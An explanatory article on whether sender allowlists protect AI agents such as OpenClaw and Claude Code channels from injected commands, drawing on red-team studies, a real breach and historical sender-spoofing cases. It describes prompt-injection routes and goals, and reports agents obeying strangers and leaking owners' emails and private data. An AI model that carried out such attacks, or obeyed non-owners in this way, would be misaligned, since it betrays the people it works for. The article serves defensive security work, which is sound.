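# Can sender allowlists protect AI agents from injected commands?

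## What is a sender allowlist, and what is it meant to stop?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, send mail, run code or move money. Many agents take instructions by chat or email, so the owner can write from a phone while the agent works on a computer somewhere else. A sender allowlist is a list of the people, accounts and services whose messages the agent accepts. Ordinary software checks each incoming message against the list and drops those from anyone else before they reach the language model.

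The need for a sender allowlist is clear in OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked," rather than exotic exploits.

Prompt injection is text that gets an agent to follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker messages the agent. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the text in something the agent will read while working for somebody else. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a pile of CVs, where one candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve them for interview.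 Web pages, emails, documents and database records can all carry such text, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that an indirect attacker needs no access to the channel between user and agent. A sender allowlist guards that channel, so its proper target is direct injection by strangers.

Definitions of "direct" injection vary. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) uses the term for any attack in which a hostile user types the instruction into the ordinary interface. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for cases where an authenticated user's command conflicts with the developer's instructions, such as when a customer tells a service bot to reveal a confidential pricing formula. An allowlist does not stop that customer, because the customer is on it.

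### Why the check sits outside the model

If models could reliably tell their owner's instructions from everything else they read, nobody would need a separate gate. An agent works in a loop, and Siu and colleagues write each turn of it as

a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

Here f is the model and a_t is its next action. The action depends on the user's prompt p, the record Tr of earlier actions and their results, and stored memory M. The owner's request is in p, while an email the agent opened two steps ago is in Tr.

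Software joins an agent's instructions, emails, documents and tool results into a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and the same layers of the network process all of it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes this as a lack of any hard boundary between instructions and data.

Older systems had the same fault, and engineers fixed it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person could command the switch by whistling. A new standard in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers now use parameterised queries to prevent this, fixing in advance what counts as the command. David C doubts that language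 models will ever get an equivalent, since a model only predicts the next token.

Developers tag parts of the text a model reads, marking one passage as the user's and another as the output of a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models go by those tags. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. When they then put every line of a conversation inside user tags, passages that sounded like the model's own reasoning still registered in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as 85% reasoning and only 2% user text. Style outweighed the tag, and an attacker can write in any style. The team also made 1,000 attempts to get agents to leak data. The attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal, was 2% where the classifier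 found the least confusion about roles and 70% where it found the most.

A lookup in ordinary code does not have this weakness. The code never interprets the message, so no wording can change the result.

### One message through the gate

Suppose that Dana has an agent that can read her files and send mail, and that she has approved her own Telegram account as a sender. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, supports this arrangement through "channels": small programs, installed as plugins, that run on the user's machine and push outside messages into an open session. Anthropic's *Channels reference* includes code for the check. A message passes through it like this:

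1. Dana writes to her bot. Telegram records which account sent the message.
2. The plugin on Dana's computer asks Telegram for new messages and receives hers.
3. The plugin reads `message.from.id`, the sender's account number, and looks it up in the set of approved numbers.
4. If the number is missing, the function stops there. The model receives nothing, and the sender gets no error.
5. If the number is present, the plugin forwards the text, which reaches the model inside a tag naming the channel it came through.

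The sender check takes one line of code. Anthropic calls a channel without this check "a prompt injection vector."

Which identifier an allowlist checks matters more than the lookup itself. A Telegram message carries both the chat's number and the sender's, and Anthropic tells developers to check the sender's. All members of a group chat share one chat number. If Dana adds her bot to a group of twenty colleagues and the plugin checks the chat number, any of the twenty can instruct an agent that reads her files, and so can anyone who joins later.

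Webhooks, which are addresses where other software posts automatic notices (that a build failed, for example), have a similar problem. Anthropic's sample webhook server reads the sender's name from a header in the request and checks it against a list with one entry, "dev". Whoever makes the request also writes the header, so the check can't confirm who sent it. That is tolerable in a demonstration that accepts connections only from the same computer, and Anthropic notes in the code that a real bridge would check the platform's user ID.

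### Getting onto the list

Few people know their Telegram account number, so Claude Code's Telegram and Discord plugins enrol senders by pairing. Anthropic's *Push events into a running session with channels* describes the procedure. Dana sends the bot any message, and the bot replies with a code. She enters the code in her Claude Code session, and the plugin adds her account number to the list. She then runs a command that sets the policy to "allowlist", which blocks anyone not on the list.

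The code appears in the chat account and Dana enters it on the computer, so it links control of the two. A stranger who finds the bot during enrolment may get a code too, but it is useless unless Dana approves it. The iMessage plugin needs no pairing for its owner because it lets through texts the owner sends to themselves. The owner adds other people by phone number or Apple ID email.

Someone might also ask the agent to add senders to the list. The Discord plugin's instructions, reproduced in Open Skill Index's *Claude-plugins-official access*, require the model to refuse to approve a pairing or change the policy if the request arrived as a channel message. It may act only on what the user types in the terminal. This protection is weaker than the allowlist lookup because it depends on the model following the instructions.

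OpenClaw offers four policies for direct messages, which OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* defines by how the software treats an unknown sender.

| Policy | What happens when a stranger writes |
|---|---|
| Pairing (default) | The bot sends a code and ignores the message until the operator approves the sender |
| Allowlist | The bot blocks the message and offers no code |
| Open | The message goes through, provided the operator has put a wildcard on the list |
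| Disabled | The bot ignores the message, as it ignores all direct messages |

Under the pairing policy, a code has eight characters and expires after an hour, and OpenClaw's *Pairing* gives a limit of three pending requests per channel account. On Telegram, the open policy lets any account that finds or guesses the bot's username command the agent. OpenClaw's *Telegram access control* recommends it only for deliberately public bots with tightly restricted tools. For a bot with one owner, like Dana's, the recommended policy is the allowlist with numeric user IDs.

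Group chats have separate settings for which groups the bot serves and which members it obeys. OpenClaw is more relaxed here than Anthropic and considers it normal to let any member of a private family or team room trigger the agent, although an earlier edition of its security guidance called open groups a last resort unless the operator fully trusted every member. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a few workplace chat channels go further and trust workspace membership by default. When any member can trigger the agent, the membership list is the allowlist, so anyone who can invite a member can add an approved sender.

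### Who sent it, and what may they order?

A bare allowlist checks who sent a message, which is authentication, and then lets any approved sender order anything the agent can do. It has no separate authorisation step to decide what each sender may order.

OpenClaw partly separates the two. Approving a sender by pairing gives them access to direct messages but not to groups. It does not normally make them an "owner", who can change the configuration and approve commands. However, if there is no owner, the first person an operator approves from the command line automatically becomes one. Operators can also restrict tools by sender. One of OpenClaw's sample configurations blocks the tools for writing and editing files in every direct chat except one.

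Without such restrictions, everyone who can message an agent can use its powers. If Dana approves a colleague so that he can ask when she is free, he can also ask for the contents of her files. Siu and colleagues describe a similar case in a company, where an employee who has no access to the salary database asks an agent that does, and the agent provides the figures. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. The agent correctly identifies the employee but discloses data the employee isn't allowed to see. In Claude Code, some channels also let approved senders remotely approve the agent's use of tools.

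Products also use the word "allowlist" for several other controls. A list of permitted recipients limits where Dana's agent can send mail, a list of permitted tools limits what it can do, and a list of permitted websites limits what it can fetch. Claude Code also has a list of the channel plugins that an organisation permits, which restricts software rather than senders. A sender allowlist limits who may instruct the agent, but once a message is through, it doesn't limit where the agent sends Dana's files.

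### Three conditions for obeying Dana

When a message from "Dana" reaches the agent, obeying it is safe only if all of these hold:

- the message came from Dana's account
- Dana was in control of the account when it was sent
- Dana wrote the words that the agent obeys.

The last condition needs exceptions, because people often want an agent to act on text they did not write. Siu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe from a website. The site's instruction to bake at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated source, but following it is harmless because it serves the task the user set. In their harder case, the recipe page also names a payment card to use for the ingredients. They call obeying that line a violation, since only the user should choose the card. Yet their formal definition exempts any outside instruction whose action serves the task, and they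 accept that paying with the named card does serve it. For Dana's agent, the safer reading is that a stranger's text may inform a task but may not determine which of her files, contacts or accounts the agent uses.

The gate tests only the first condition, and it depends on the platform to identify the account correctly. If a thief uses Dana's unlocked phone, the lookup succeeds because the account number is still hers. It also succeeds if Dana forwards a supplier's email and asks the agent to deal with it, even if the email contains a line telling the agent to send a file to an outside address. Siu and colleagues argue that verifying the source of an order requires knowing which inputs caused the action and where those inputs came from. The allowlist provides neither piece of information, because it records only which account delivered the message.

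OpenClaw acknowledges the gap under the heading "Prompt injection does not require public DMs", and warns that an agent only its owner can message may still read hostile text in emails, attachments or pasted logs. Its settings treat who can trigger the agent separately from what text accompanies the trigger. By default, when an approved sender replies in a thread, the model also receives the quoted messages and thread history, including messages from people not on the list.

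## How much does the check stop when it works?

The best evidence for sender allowlists comes from agents that ran without one. If strangers who message an agent usually get what they ask for, software that drops their messages prevents those attacks. This assumes that the software identifies senders correctly, which it sometimes fails to do. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 13 security advisories about ways around OpenClaw's allowlists, which relied on identity fields that can change.

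### Requests from strangers in open group chats

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, attacked a live OpenClaw installation. They gave the agent a command shell, a Gmail account, test accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and a real cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They also filled a folder with an invented person's files. Their attacks had five goals:

- find wallet files and email them to an outsider
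- switch off the firewall and automatic security updates
- download and run an unknown script
- forward a summary of the private inbox
- transfer cryptocurrency.

The team ran 169 attack cases on each of five models. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded. The team also checked for any traces the attack should have left, such as a sent email or a wallet transaction.

The attacks reached the agent by seven routes: three group chats, the inbox, a document on the agent's machine, a web tutorial and code repositories. For email, the document and the tutorial, the owner gave the agent an ordinary task, such as checking the five latest emails and replying, and the agent came across the hostile text while doing it. The team combined ten ways of disguising the attack with five attack goals, which gave 50 cases for each of these routes.

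In the much simpler group attacks, a member mentioned the agent by name and asked for the harmful act, sometimes with a pretext such as urgency. The group policy was "open", so any member could trigger the agent. The attack worked even from an account that had never paired with the agent and couldn't message it privately. Zhao and colleagues classify all their cases as indirect injection, although a stranger's order in a chat is direct injection.

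| Where the attack arrived | Cases per model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
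| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| All cases, if an allowlist had dropped the group messages | 169 | 1.8% | 7.7% | 18.3% | 18.9% | 20.7% |

The last row is a calculation rather than a test result. It counts the 15 group attacks as failures and keeps all other results the same. On Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant of the five models, successful attacks fall from 18 to 3. On GLM-5, 32 of the 47 remain, because that model also followed planted instructions in half of the document cases. These totals depend on the benchmark's mix of cases, and real attackers may favour other routes.

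Strangers wrote the attack emails too, but an allowlist on the chat channel would not have stopped them. The owner sent the request to read the inbox, so the check would have let it through. An owner could also apply an allowlist to the inbox, so that the agent sees mail only from approved senders, but the agent would then miss every first enquiry from a new customer.

### Why the plain requests worked

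Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause in OpenClaw's code. When the agent fetched an email, a file or a web page, the software added the text to the model's context with the role "toolResult", which marks it as tool output. It gave group messages the role "user", the same as the owner's messages. The model therefore had no structural sign that a group member's order came from someone other than the owner. OpenClaw separately restricted some tools to owners, but the team concluded that those restrictions alone couldn't keep group members from influencing the model.

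*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) traces the problem to the design assumption that each message comes from the assistant's one trusted operator. That assumption is reasonable for a personal assistant, but it weakens once the owner adds the assistant to a group.

The role probably isn't the whole explanation. In the experiments described earlier, Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage can outweigh its tag. The routes also differed because an attack email had to draw the agent away from the job its owner had set, while a group message was itself the job. Zhao and colleagues call the role a main cause, but they don't report changing it and repeating the attacks. An allowlist would work under either explanation, since the model would never receive the message.

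### Agents that obeyed people other than their owners

LivePI used prepared attacks, whereas *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) let people improvise. The study set up six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, persistent memory, unrestricted shell access, and an owner who configured it and held administrative control. The agents communicated by email and on Discord, a group chat service. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

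One of the eleven main case studies examined whether agents would take instructions from non-owners. A researcher asked two agents belonging to a colleague to run commands, list and open files, and transfer data. The agents complied with most of the requests, even ones that had no evident purpose and did not benefit the owner, but they refused to hand over their configuration files.

Another researcher told an agent called Ash that he was short of time and needed a list of recent emails to solve a problem. Ash gave him a file of 124 email records, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text of the messages, Ash sent nine emails unrelated to him.

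The agents refused some requests from non-owners, but not reliably. One became suspicious and refused to arrange a meeting with its owner, but disclosed the owner's private email address. In another case, an agent refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number in an email, but when the team asked for the whole email, the agent supplied it with the number still in it.

An allowlist containing only the owner would have dropped all of these requests, without relying on the agents to judge which were harmless. It would also have made the agents useless to everyone else on the server. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures happen, which takes only one example. They did not try to estimate how often, so their study gives no rate to compare with LivePI's.

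### A stolen publishing credential

The same weakness has caused at least one real breach. In December 2025 the maintainers of Cline, an open-source programming tool, added an AI agent to sort the bug reports and requests people file on GitHub, a code-hosting site. adnanthekhan's *Clinejection* reports that any attacker with a GitHub account could exploit the agent until 9 February 2026.

Attackers did so that month, putting an injection in the title of a report and stealing the credential for publishing new versions of Cline (The Hacker News, 2026). They then released an unauthorised version, which stayed available for about eight hours and installed a different AI agent on users' machines. That agent was not malicious, but the attackers could as easily have distributed malware.

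Cline's agent ran on a GitHub tool made by Anthropic that checks senders. By default, only people with permission to change a project's code can trigger the tool, and Anthropic labels the setting that lifts this limit "RISKY". With the limit in place, a stranger's report could not have started the agent. But the maintainers had added the agent to handle strangers' reports, so the limit would also have removed most of the agent's benefit.

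### Can the model turn strangers away by itself?

Some agents have resisted injected commands without a sender check. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw assistant and make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6, the same model that carried out all 15 group requests in LivePI.

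Irarrázaval had told the assistant never to reveal credentials, run commands or send data out on the basis of an email. Email attacks on this model also rarely worked in LivePI, succeeding in 1 of 50 cases. Together these results suggest that a good model can resist most hostile email while still obeying a stranger in a chat. But Irarrázaval tested only email, and the challenge involved a single secret.

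Even the failed attempts caused problems. Irarrázaval spent $500 processing the emails, and Google suspended the account because so many arrived. An allowlist in front of the model would have saved the processing fees, but the emails would still have reached Google.

Other tests have also found low attack success rates. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 competition with 272,000 attacks, where 0.5% succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers counted an attack as successful only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user, so these figures leave out harmful acts that the user could have noticed.

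A 0.5% success rate is less reassuring when a stranger can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, an attacker would have even odds of at least one success after about 140 messages. Real attempts are not independent, and Irarrázaval's assistant withstood far more than 140. Still, an owner without an allowlist has to rely on the model to resist every attempt, and the attacker chooses how many to make.

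An owner might instead write the sender rule into the agent's instructions and leave the model to apply it. According to a second-hand account on DEV Community, the security company Varonis tested an agent whose configuration contained a strict rule to verify senders. An urgent request overrode the rule in the first test, and a request that merely looked routine did so in the second. The deception worked on both models Varonis tried.

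### No direct comparison

None of these tests ran the same agent with and without a sender allowlist, and apparently no published test has done so for the channel through which people instruct an agent. Zhao and colleagues tried only one defence in LivePI, which filtered prompts and checked tool calls. The claim that an allowlist protects an agent is therefore an inference, though a simple one, because a message that software drops before the model runs can't affect what the model does.

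How much an owner would gain is less certain. LivePI's group cases are five requests, each sent once on three platforms. Even if these 15 trials were a random sample, 15 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 80%. Newer models have replaced all five that LivePI tested, and they may be less likely to follow a stranger's order without checking it.

The installation may also have been more exposed than a typical one. Zhao and colleagues describe the open group policy as OpenClaw's default. OpenClaw's *Groups* (2026) listed "open" as the default on 10 January 2026, but by 12 January OpenClaw had changed the entry to "allowlist". The team tested a release from late March, so the paper's account of the default conflicts with the documentation. Under the documented default, OpenClaw blocks group members until the owner approves them, so the LivePI group attacks would work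 only if the owner had opened the group.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a study of messages between agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested 14 kinds of attack, with 50 messages for each, on a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. The study then required every agent to sign its messages cryptographically, and receiving agents set aside unsigned ones. The signature confirms which agent sent a message, much as an allowlist confirms which account sent it.

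| Route of the attack | Success without signatures | Success with signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% |
| Orders typed by a user | 19% | 19% |
| Text returned by tools | 43% | 43% |

The sender check stopped nearly all injected commands sent through the channel it guarded and had no effect on the other two channels, as one would expect.

There is reason to be cautious about the exact size of the drop. Paul and Nandy say signatures stop three of the four kinds of attack between agents. The fourth succeeded 28% of the time before signing, so if signing had no effect on it, the average for the group could not fall below 7%, even if the other three never succeeded. It is unclear why signatures would stop an agent that has already fallen for an injection, since that agent can sign its own messages. The models tested were also old (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama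 3).

### Who can still attack

A working allowlist blocks anyone who can attack the agent only by messaging it from an unapproved account. This includes strangers who discover the bot's username and group members the owner never approved. They are blocked regardless of which model the agent uses or how many times they try.

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) calls the attacker who remains when the check works "untrusted-but-admitted", meaning someone whose words reach the agent by a route that the owner has switched on but does not fully trust. The paper assumes that this attacker cannot get around pairing. Its examples include a contact whom the owner has paired but barely trusts, the sender of an email, and whoever wrote a web page that the agent fetches.

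Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested how much harm an admitted contact can do through OpenClaw and three similar agents. They used the recommended default settings wherever possible and assumed that the pairing process was secure. Eleven of their attacks needed only an account that could talk to the agent. All eleven worked on OpenClaw, seven on IronClaw, six on NemoClaw and three on Nanobot. On all four, one user could extract another user's data and make the agent send messages to people it had no reason to contact.

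The team recorded a success if any of three attempts worked, so these counts show which attacks are possible but not how often they succeed. They ran the main tests on a single open-weight model, Qwen 3.5. When they repeated the attacks on IronClaw with GPT-5.5, they failed to steal another user's data within their budget.

OpenClaw's default settings add to the risk if Dana approves her colleague. They put direct messages from all approved senders into one shared session, so his questions and her private instructions end up in the same conversation. Another setting gives each sender a separate session, and OpenClaw's security audit recommends that setting when it detects several people messaging the agent. For users who might attack one another, OpenClaw recommends separate installations, because users with separate sessions still share control of the same machine.

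If Dana is the only sender on the allowlist, her colleague can't do any of this from his own account. But she can still ask the agent to work through a to-do list that somebody else has edited. LivePI tested this setup in its document cases, where the attack success rate ranged from 0% on Claude Opus 4.6 to 50% on GLM-5.

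## What happened when earlier systems obeyed commands by sender?

A sender allowlist is only as reliable as its information about who sent each message. Long before language models, several widely used systems carried out commands because the message showed an approved name, email address or phone number. Anyone who could forge one of these could issue commands as an approved sender.

### Domain names and the MAIL-FROM check

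In the 1990s a company called Network Solutions ran InterNIC, which registered internet domain names. Each domain's record listed its name servers, the machines that tell other computers where to find its website and deliver its mail. To change the record, one of the domain's listed contacts sent InterNIC an email. Singh and Kosters (1996), in *The InterNIC Guardian Object*, warned that this was a weak check because people can forge email, and that one unauthorised change could take a company off the internet until somebody reversed it. They proposed that each contact choose one of these checks:

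- MAIL-FROM, which compared the message's From line with the contact's address
- CRYPT-PW, which required a password in the message
- PGP, which required a cryptographic signature made with the program Pretty Good Privacy.

MAIL-FROM was the weakest check and also the default. Also by default, contacts heard about a change only after it had taken effect.

On 16 October 1998 someone forged an email asking InterNIC to change the name servers for aol.com, and InterNIC did so, according to the CNET News.com report *Hack Puts AOL Off Limits* (1998). Kornblum (1998), in *DNS glitch keeps AOL off limits*, reported that incoming mail for the 13 million members of America Online (AOL), along with visitors to its website, went to the servers of an unrelated firm, Autonet. Autonet's connection and name server could not handle the load, according to Hares (1998), who described the day from inside the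 firm in *AOL DNS*. InterNIC expected the internet's root servers to take 18 hours to pick up the correction.

Emery (1998), replying to Hares on a network operators' mailing list, wrote that AOL had relied on MAIL-FROM, so "even a crude forgery" was enough. Emery added that AOL's contacts received a notice of the change but did not act on it in time.

Network Solutions kept MAIL-FROM as the default check but eventually added confirmation to it. Clark (2000), in *Network Solutions Enhances Domain Security*, reported that from July 2000 the company would email a contact and wait for a reply before changing anything. This works only if a forger can't produce the reply. In a discussion reproduced in *Anyone can take over virtually any domain on the net* (Vision, 2000), Thomas Reinke had already complained that Network Solutions' confirmations carried no tracking number, so an attacker could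 forge both the request and the confirmation. Requiring the contact to send back a random code from the company's email would have shown that the person replying could read the mailbox.

Even a code can't show that the mailbox still belongs to the same person. Another contributor to that discussion, Kristofer Haight, described a domain whose owner had used a Hotmail address as the contact. Microsoft deleted unused accounts, and someone tried to register that address every day for almost a year until it came free, then had the domain transferred to Haight.

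The RIPE NCC, which keeps the registry of internet addresses for Europe and nearby regions, used MAIL-FROM as well. Robachevsky (2002), in *Deprecation of the MAIL-FROM auth scheme*, told the registry's members that forgers had recently hijacked several records and that staff had spent time investigating and restoring them. The registry withdrew the method in stages between May and August 2002. RIPE NCC's *Phasing Out of the "MAIL-FROM" Authorisation Scheme* (2002) argued that MAIL-FROM was in some ways worse than no check, because users might think it protected them.

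Record owners had to switch to a password or a PGP signature. An owner could install the new password only by writing from the address on the old MAIL-FROM line, so a forger could in principle have made the switch first. According to RIPE NCC, about 1,500 records whose owners missed the deadline stayed locked until staff dealt with them. The passwords also travelled in unencrypted email, where others could intercept them. They still lasted a long time. *RIPE Database Services Overview* (Herrán, 2025) gives the end of 2025 as the date for removing them.

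### Usenet's control messages

Usenet is a network of discussion groups whose posts are copied from server to server. Posts called control messages create or delete groups. For years one man, David C Lawrence, issued these messages for the eight main families of groups, and administrators set their servers to obey any control message that carried his name. Lawrence recalls in *pgpverify* that malicious users soon learned to forge his name. They could create or delete any group in those families, at least temporarily, and forgeries became more common as Usenet grew.

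Ordinary users could also cancel their own posts, and people forged those commands too. Westword's *Hunting Rabbits, Serving Spam* describes forged cancellations that removed other people's posts from a group where critics of Scientology gathered.

Lawrence wrote a program that lets servers check a signature on each control message. The person in charge of a family of groups creates a pair of keys, publishes one and uses the other to sign. The server then decides whether to act based on which key signed the message, not the name in the From line.

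An ordinary PGP signature covered only the body of a message, but some of the information that determined what a control message did was in its headers. Lawrence's *Authentication of Usenet Group Changes* explains that the new system therefore signed several headers as well. Administrators could test it by changing the group's name in a signed sample and checking that verification failed. The server software D News accepted a valid signature from any key the administrator had stored, without checking whose it was. This was adequate only if every stored key belonged to someone trusted to manage groups.

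Lindsey (2000), in *Signed Headers in Mail and Netnews*, found the program in widespread use and judged it very successful against malicious attacks.

PGP did much worse at Network Solutions. Shaw (1999), in *Internic and PGP*, complained that the PGP option had not worked for at least four months. The next year, a customer wrote to the network operators' list that, according to people inside the company, very few customers used it (NANOG, 2000). The number of people who had to sign may explain part of the difference. On Usenet, a handful of maintainers signed messages and software checked them, while at Network Solutions each customer had to manage a key. Dana's agent is closer to the Usenet case because one person signs and one machine checks.

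### Commands by text message

Twitter users could once post, follow people and block them by sending a text message. Twitter matched each text to an account by the phone number it appeared to come from. In *Twitter is apparently vulnerable to an SMS spoofing vulnerability*, Rudenberg (2012) showed that anyone who knew a user's number could forge texts from it through an online messaging service. Facebook and the payment service Venmo had the same flaw and fixed it after he reported it. iTnews' *Twitter partially fixes SMS security hole* reported that a forger could use all of Twitter's text commands, and that the company acted only after Rudenberg said he would publish.

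Marlinspike gave Twitter's side in *Twitter and SMS Spoofing*. Users in the United States texted a short code, a special five-digit number, and Marlinspike said nobody could send a text with a false source to a short code. Users in countries without short codes texted an ordinary phone number, and Twitter had offered them a PIN since 2007. Rudenberg also preferred short codes. SC Media reported that he suggested another remedy, asking the sender to repeat back a short random string.

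The short code's protection depended on the phone network. In *New Threats to SMS-Assisted Mobile Internet Services from 4G LTE*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2015) found that after one large American carrier moved text messages to its 4G network, a phone could state its own sender number, which the carrier did not properly check. By sending forged texts to Facebook's short code, the team posted updates, added friends and liked pages, using only their own test accounts. They reported that the attack also applied to Twitter.

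Of the 64 text-message services studied, 53 were vulnerable to at least one of the attacks tested. In most cases the attacker could only sign people up for marketing texts they had not asked for, which might expose the company to lawsuits over spam. Other services let an attacker charge a charitable donation to the victim by forging a text.

To enrol a phone number with Facebook, a user logged in, sent a text from the phone and entered the reply code on the website, much like the pairing procedure for Dana's Telegram bot. After that, Facebook trusted the number indefinitely. Tu and colleagues used six functions over 28 days without needing a password. Careful enrolment establishes who owns a number, but trust in each later command still depends on whether the number attached to it can be trusted.

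Twitter's problem returned in December 2018, when the security firm Insinia posted from the accounts of Louis Theroux, Eamonn Holmes and several other well-known people. One of them, the journalist Simon Calder, had not given permission (BBC News, *Security firm hijacks high-profile Twitter accounts*). Twitter announced a fix, but Insinia reportedly got around it (9to5Mac, *Security researchers hijack celebrity Twitter accounts, and prove claimed fix failed*).

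In August 2019 attackers posted by text message from the account of Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey. They had taken over his phone number, so their texts passed Twitter's sender check without forgery. Twitter suspended posting by text the following week, as BNN Bloomberg's *Twitter stops letting people tweet via text after Dorsey hack* reported, and later ended it in most countries, according to Sophos' *Twitter turns off SMS-based tweeting in most countries*.

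### How a signed command works

Suppose Dana stops using Telegram and instructs her agent through an app that signs her messages. The steps below largely follow *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design in which every message to an agent carries proof of who sent it.

1. **Key enrolment.** The app creates a private key, which stays on Dana's phone, and a matching public key. Dana enters the public key on the computer where the agent runs.
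2. **Preparing the message.** Dana types "Pay the electrician £400." The app makes a record containing her user ID, the session, a hash of the message (a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes), a random one-time number and the time.
3. **Signature.** The app computes a signature from the record and the private key, and sends it with the message.
4. **Verification.** Software on Dana's computer checks that the time is within 300 seconds of its own clock, that the signature matches her public key and the message she sent, and that it has not seen the one-time number before.
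5. **Delivery.** If every check passes, the software passes the text to the model. Otherwise it rejects the message.

*aiAuthZ* uses one secret key that the user and the checking software share. This is simpler than a key pair, but a thief who copies the key from the checking software can sign as Dana. With a key pair, the checking software stores only the public key, which can't produce signatures.

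*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a scheme for robots controlled by language models, sets out the mathematics. If m is the record, sk the private key and pk the public key, then

σ = Sign_sk(m), and Verify_pk(m, σ) = 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it is not.

Under the usual standard of security, even an attacker who has obtained signatures on records of their own choosing should have only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new record.

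An old record's signature stays valid, however, so somebody who copied Dana's payment order could send it ten more times without forging anything, which security engineers call a replay. The timestamp stops copies that arrive after five minutes, and the one-time number stops those that arrive sooner. *aiAuthZ* looks up and stores the number in a single operation, so two copies arriving together can't both get through. It can delete the number once the timestamp alone would be enough to reject the message.

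The receiver also has to check exactly the same characters that the sender signed. *aiAuthZ* puts the fields in a fixed order and removes spaces before signing. Lindsey complained that Usenet's program could not handle the small changes mail systems make to a message in transit, which would invalidate a signature even though nobody had tampered with the message.

Enrolment still needs care. Sassaman (2001) noted that Network Solutions customers registered a PGP key by typing its ID into a box that took only eight characters. Eight hexadecimal characters allow about 4.3 billion combinations, few enough for an attacker to keep generating keys until one has the same ID. Dana's computer should store the whole public key, not just its ID.

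### What Dana's signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone holding Dana's private key signed exactly these words, for this session, in the last few minutes. She no longer has to rely on Telegram, a phone company or a From line to identify her. (The DKIM signatures that mail servers add today are weaker evidence of this, since they vouch for a domain and not for Dana.)

A valid signature doesn't show that Dana was holding the phone. A thief who has the private key, or the unlocked phone with the app open, can sign whatever they like until Dana removes the public key from the computer.

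A valid signature also doesn't show that Dana wrote the words. If she forwards the supplier's email with its hidden line, the app signs that line along with her own text, and verification succeeds because nobody has altered the message.

This matters more for an agent than it did for a Usenet server. A signed control message named one action and one group, so the server had nothing to interpret. Dana's signature covers a passage of ordinary language, and what the agent does depends on how the model interprets it afterwards.

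*AuthGuard-R* avoids this by having the operator sign a structured mission. The structured version controls what the robot does, and the software keeps the original sentence only as an explanation for people. Dana's app could likewise show her "send lease.pdf to Tom" and ask her to sign that. She would have to settle the details before the agent started, which suits a payment better than a request to sort out her inbox.

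### Signed instructions for agents

Some schemes are called "signed" but use no cryptography. The survey *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) describes Signed-Prompt, in which GPT-4 rewrites permitted commands in a special encoding and the application refuses commands without it. Because a model does both the encoding and the decoding, an attacker's wording might influence this check in a way it could not influence ordinary code.

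*aiAuthZ* uses real signatures and extends them to the agent's actions. Every tool call must include the identifier of the user's latest verified message, which expires after a limited time. An agent therefore can't start moving money if Dana hasn't instructed it recently. But if she asks it to read her email and a message in the inbox contains an injected command, the resulting tool call can include the identifier of her request. The identifier shows only that Dana made a recent request, so other rules have to decide whether the tool call is part of what she asked for.

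When agents pass work to one another, a newly signed request can also carry an old approval. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from replaying the whole request. Suppose Dana approves one payment and her agent passes the approval to a payment agent. Her agent could later send a second request with a new signature and a new one-time number, but attach the same approval. The second request would be authentic, even though Dana agreed to pay only once. The system in that study gives the approval its own one-time number, which the receiving agent checks and then marks as used.

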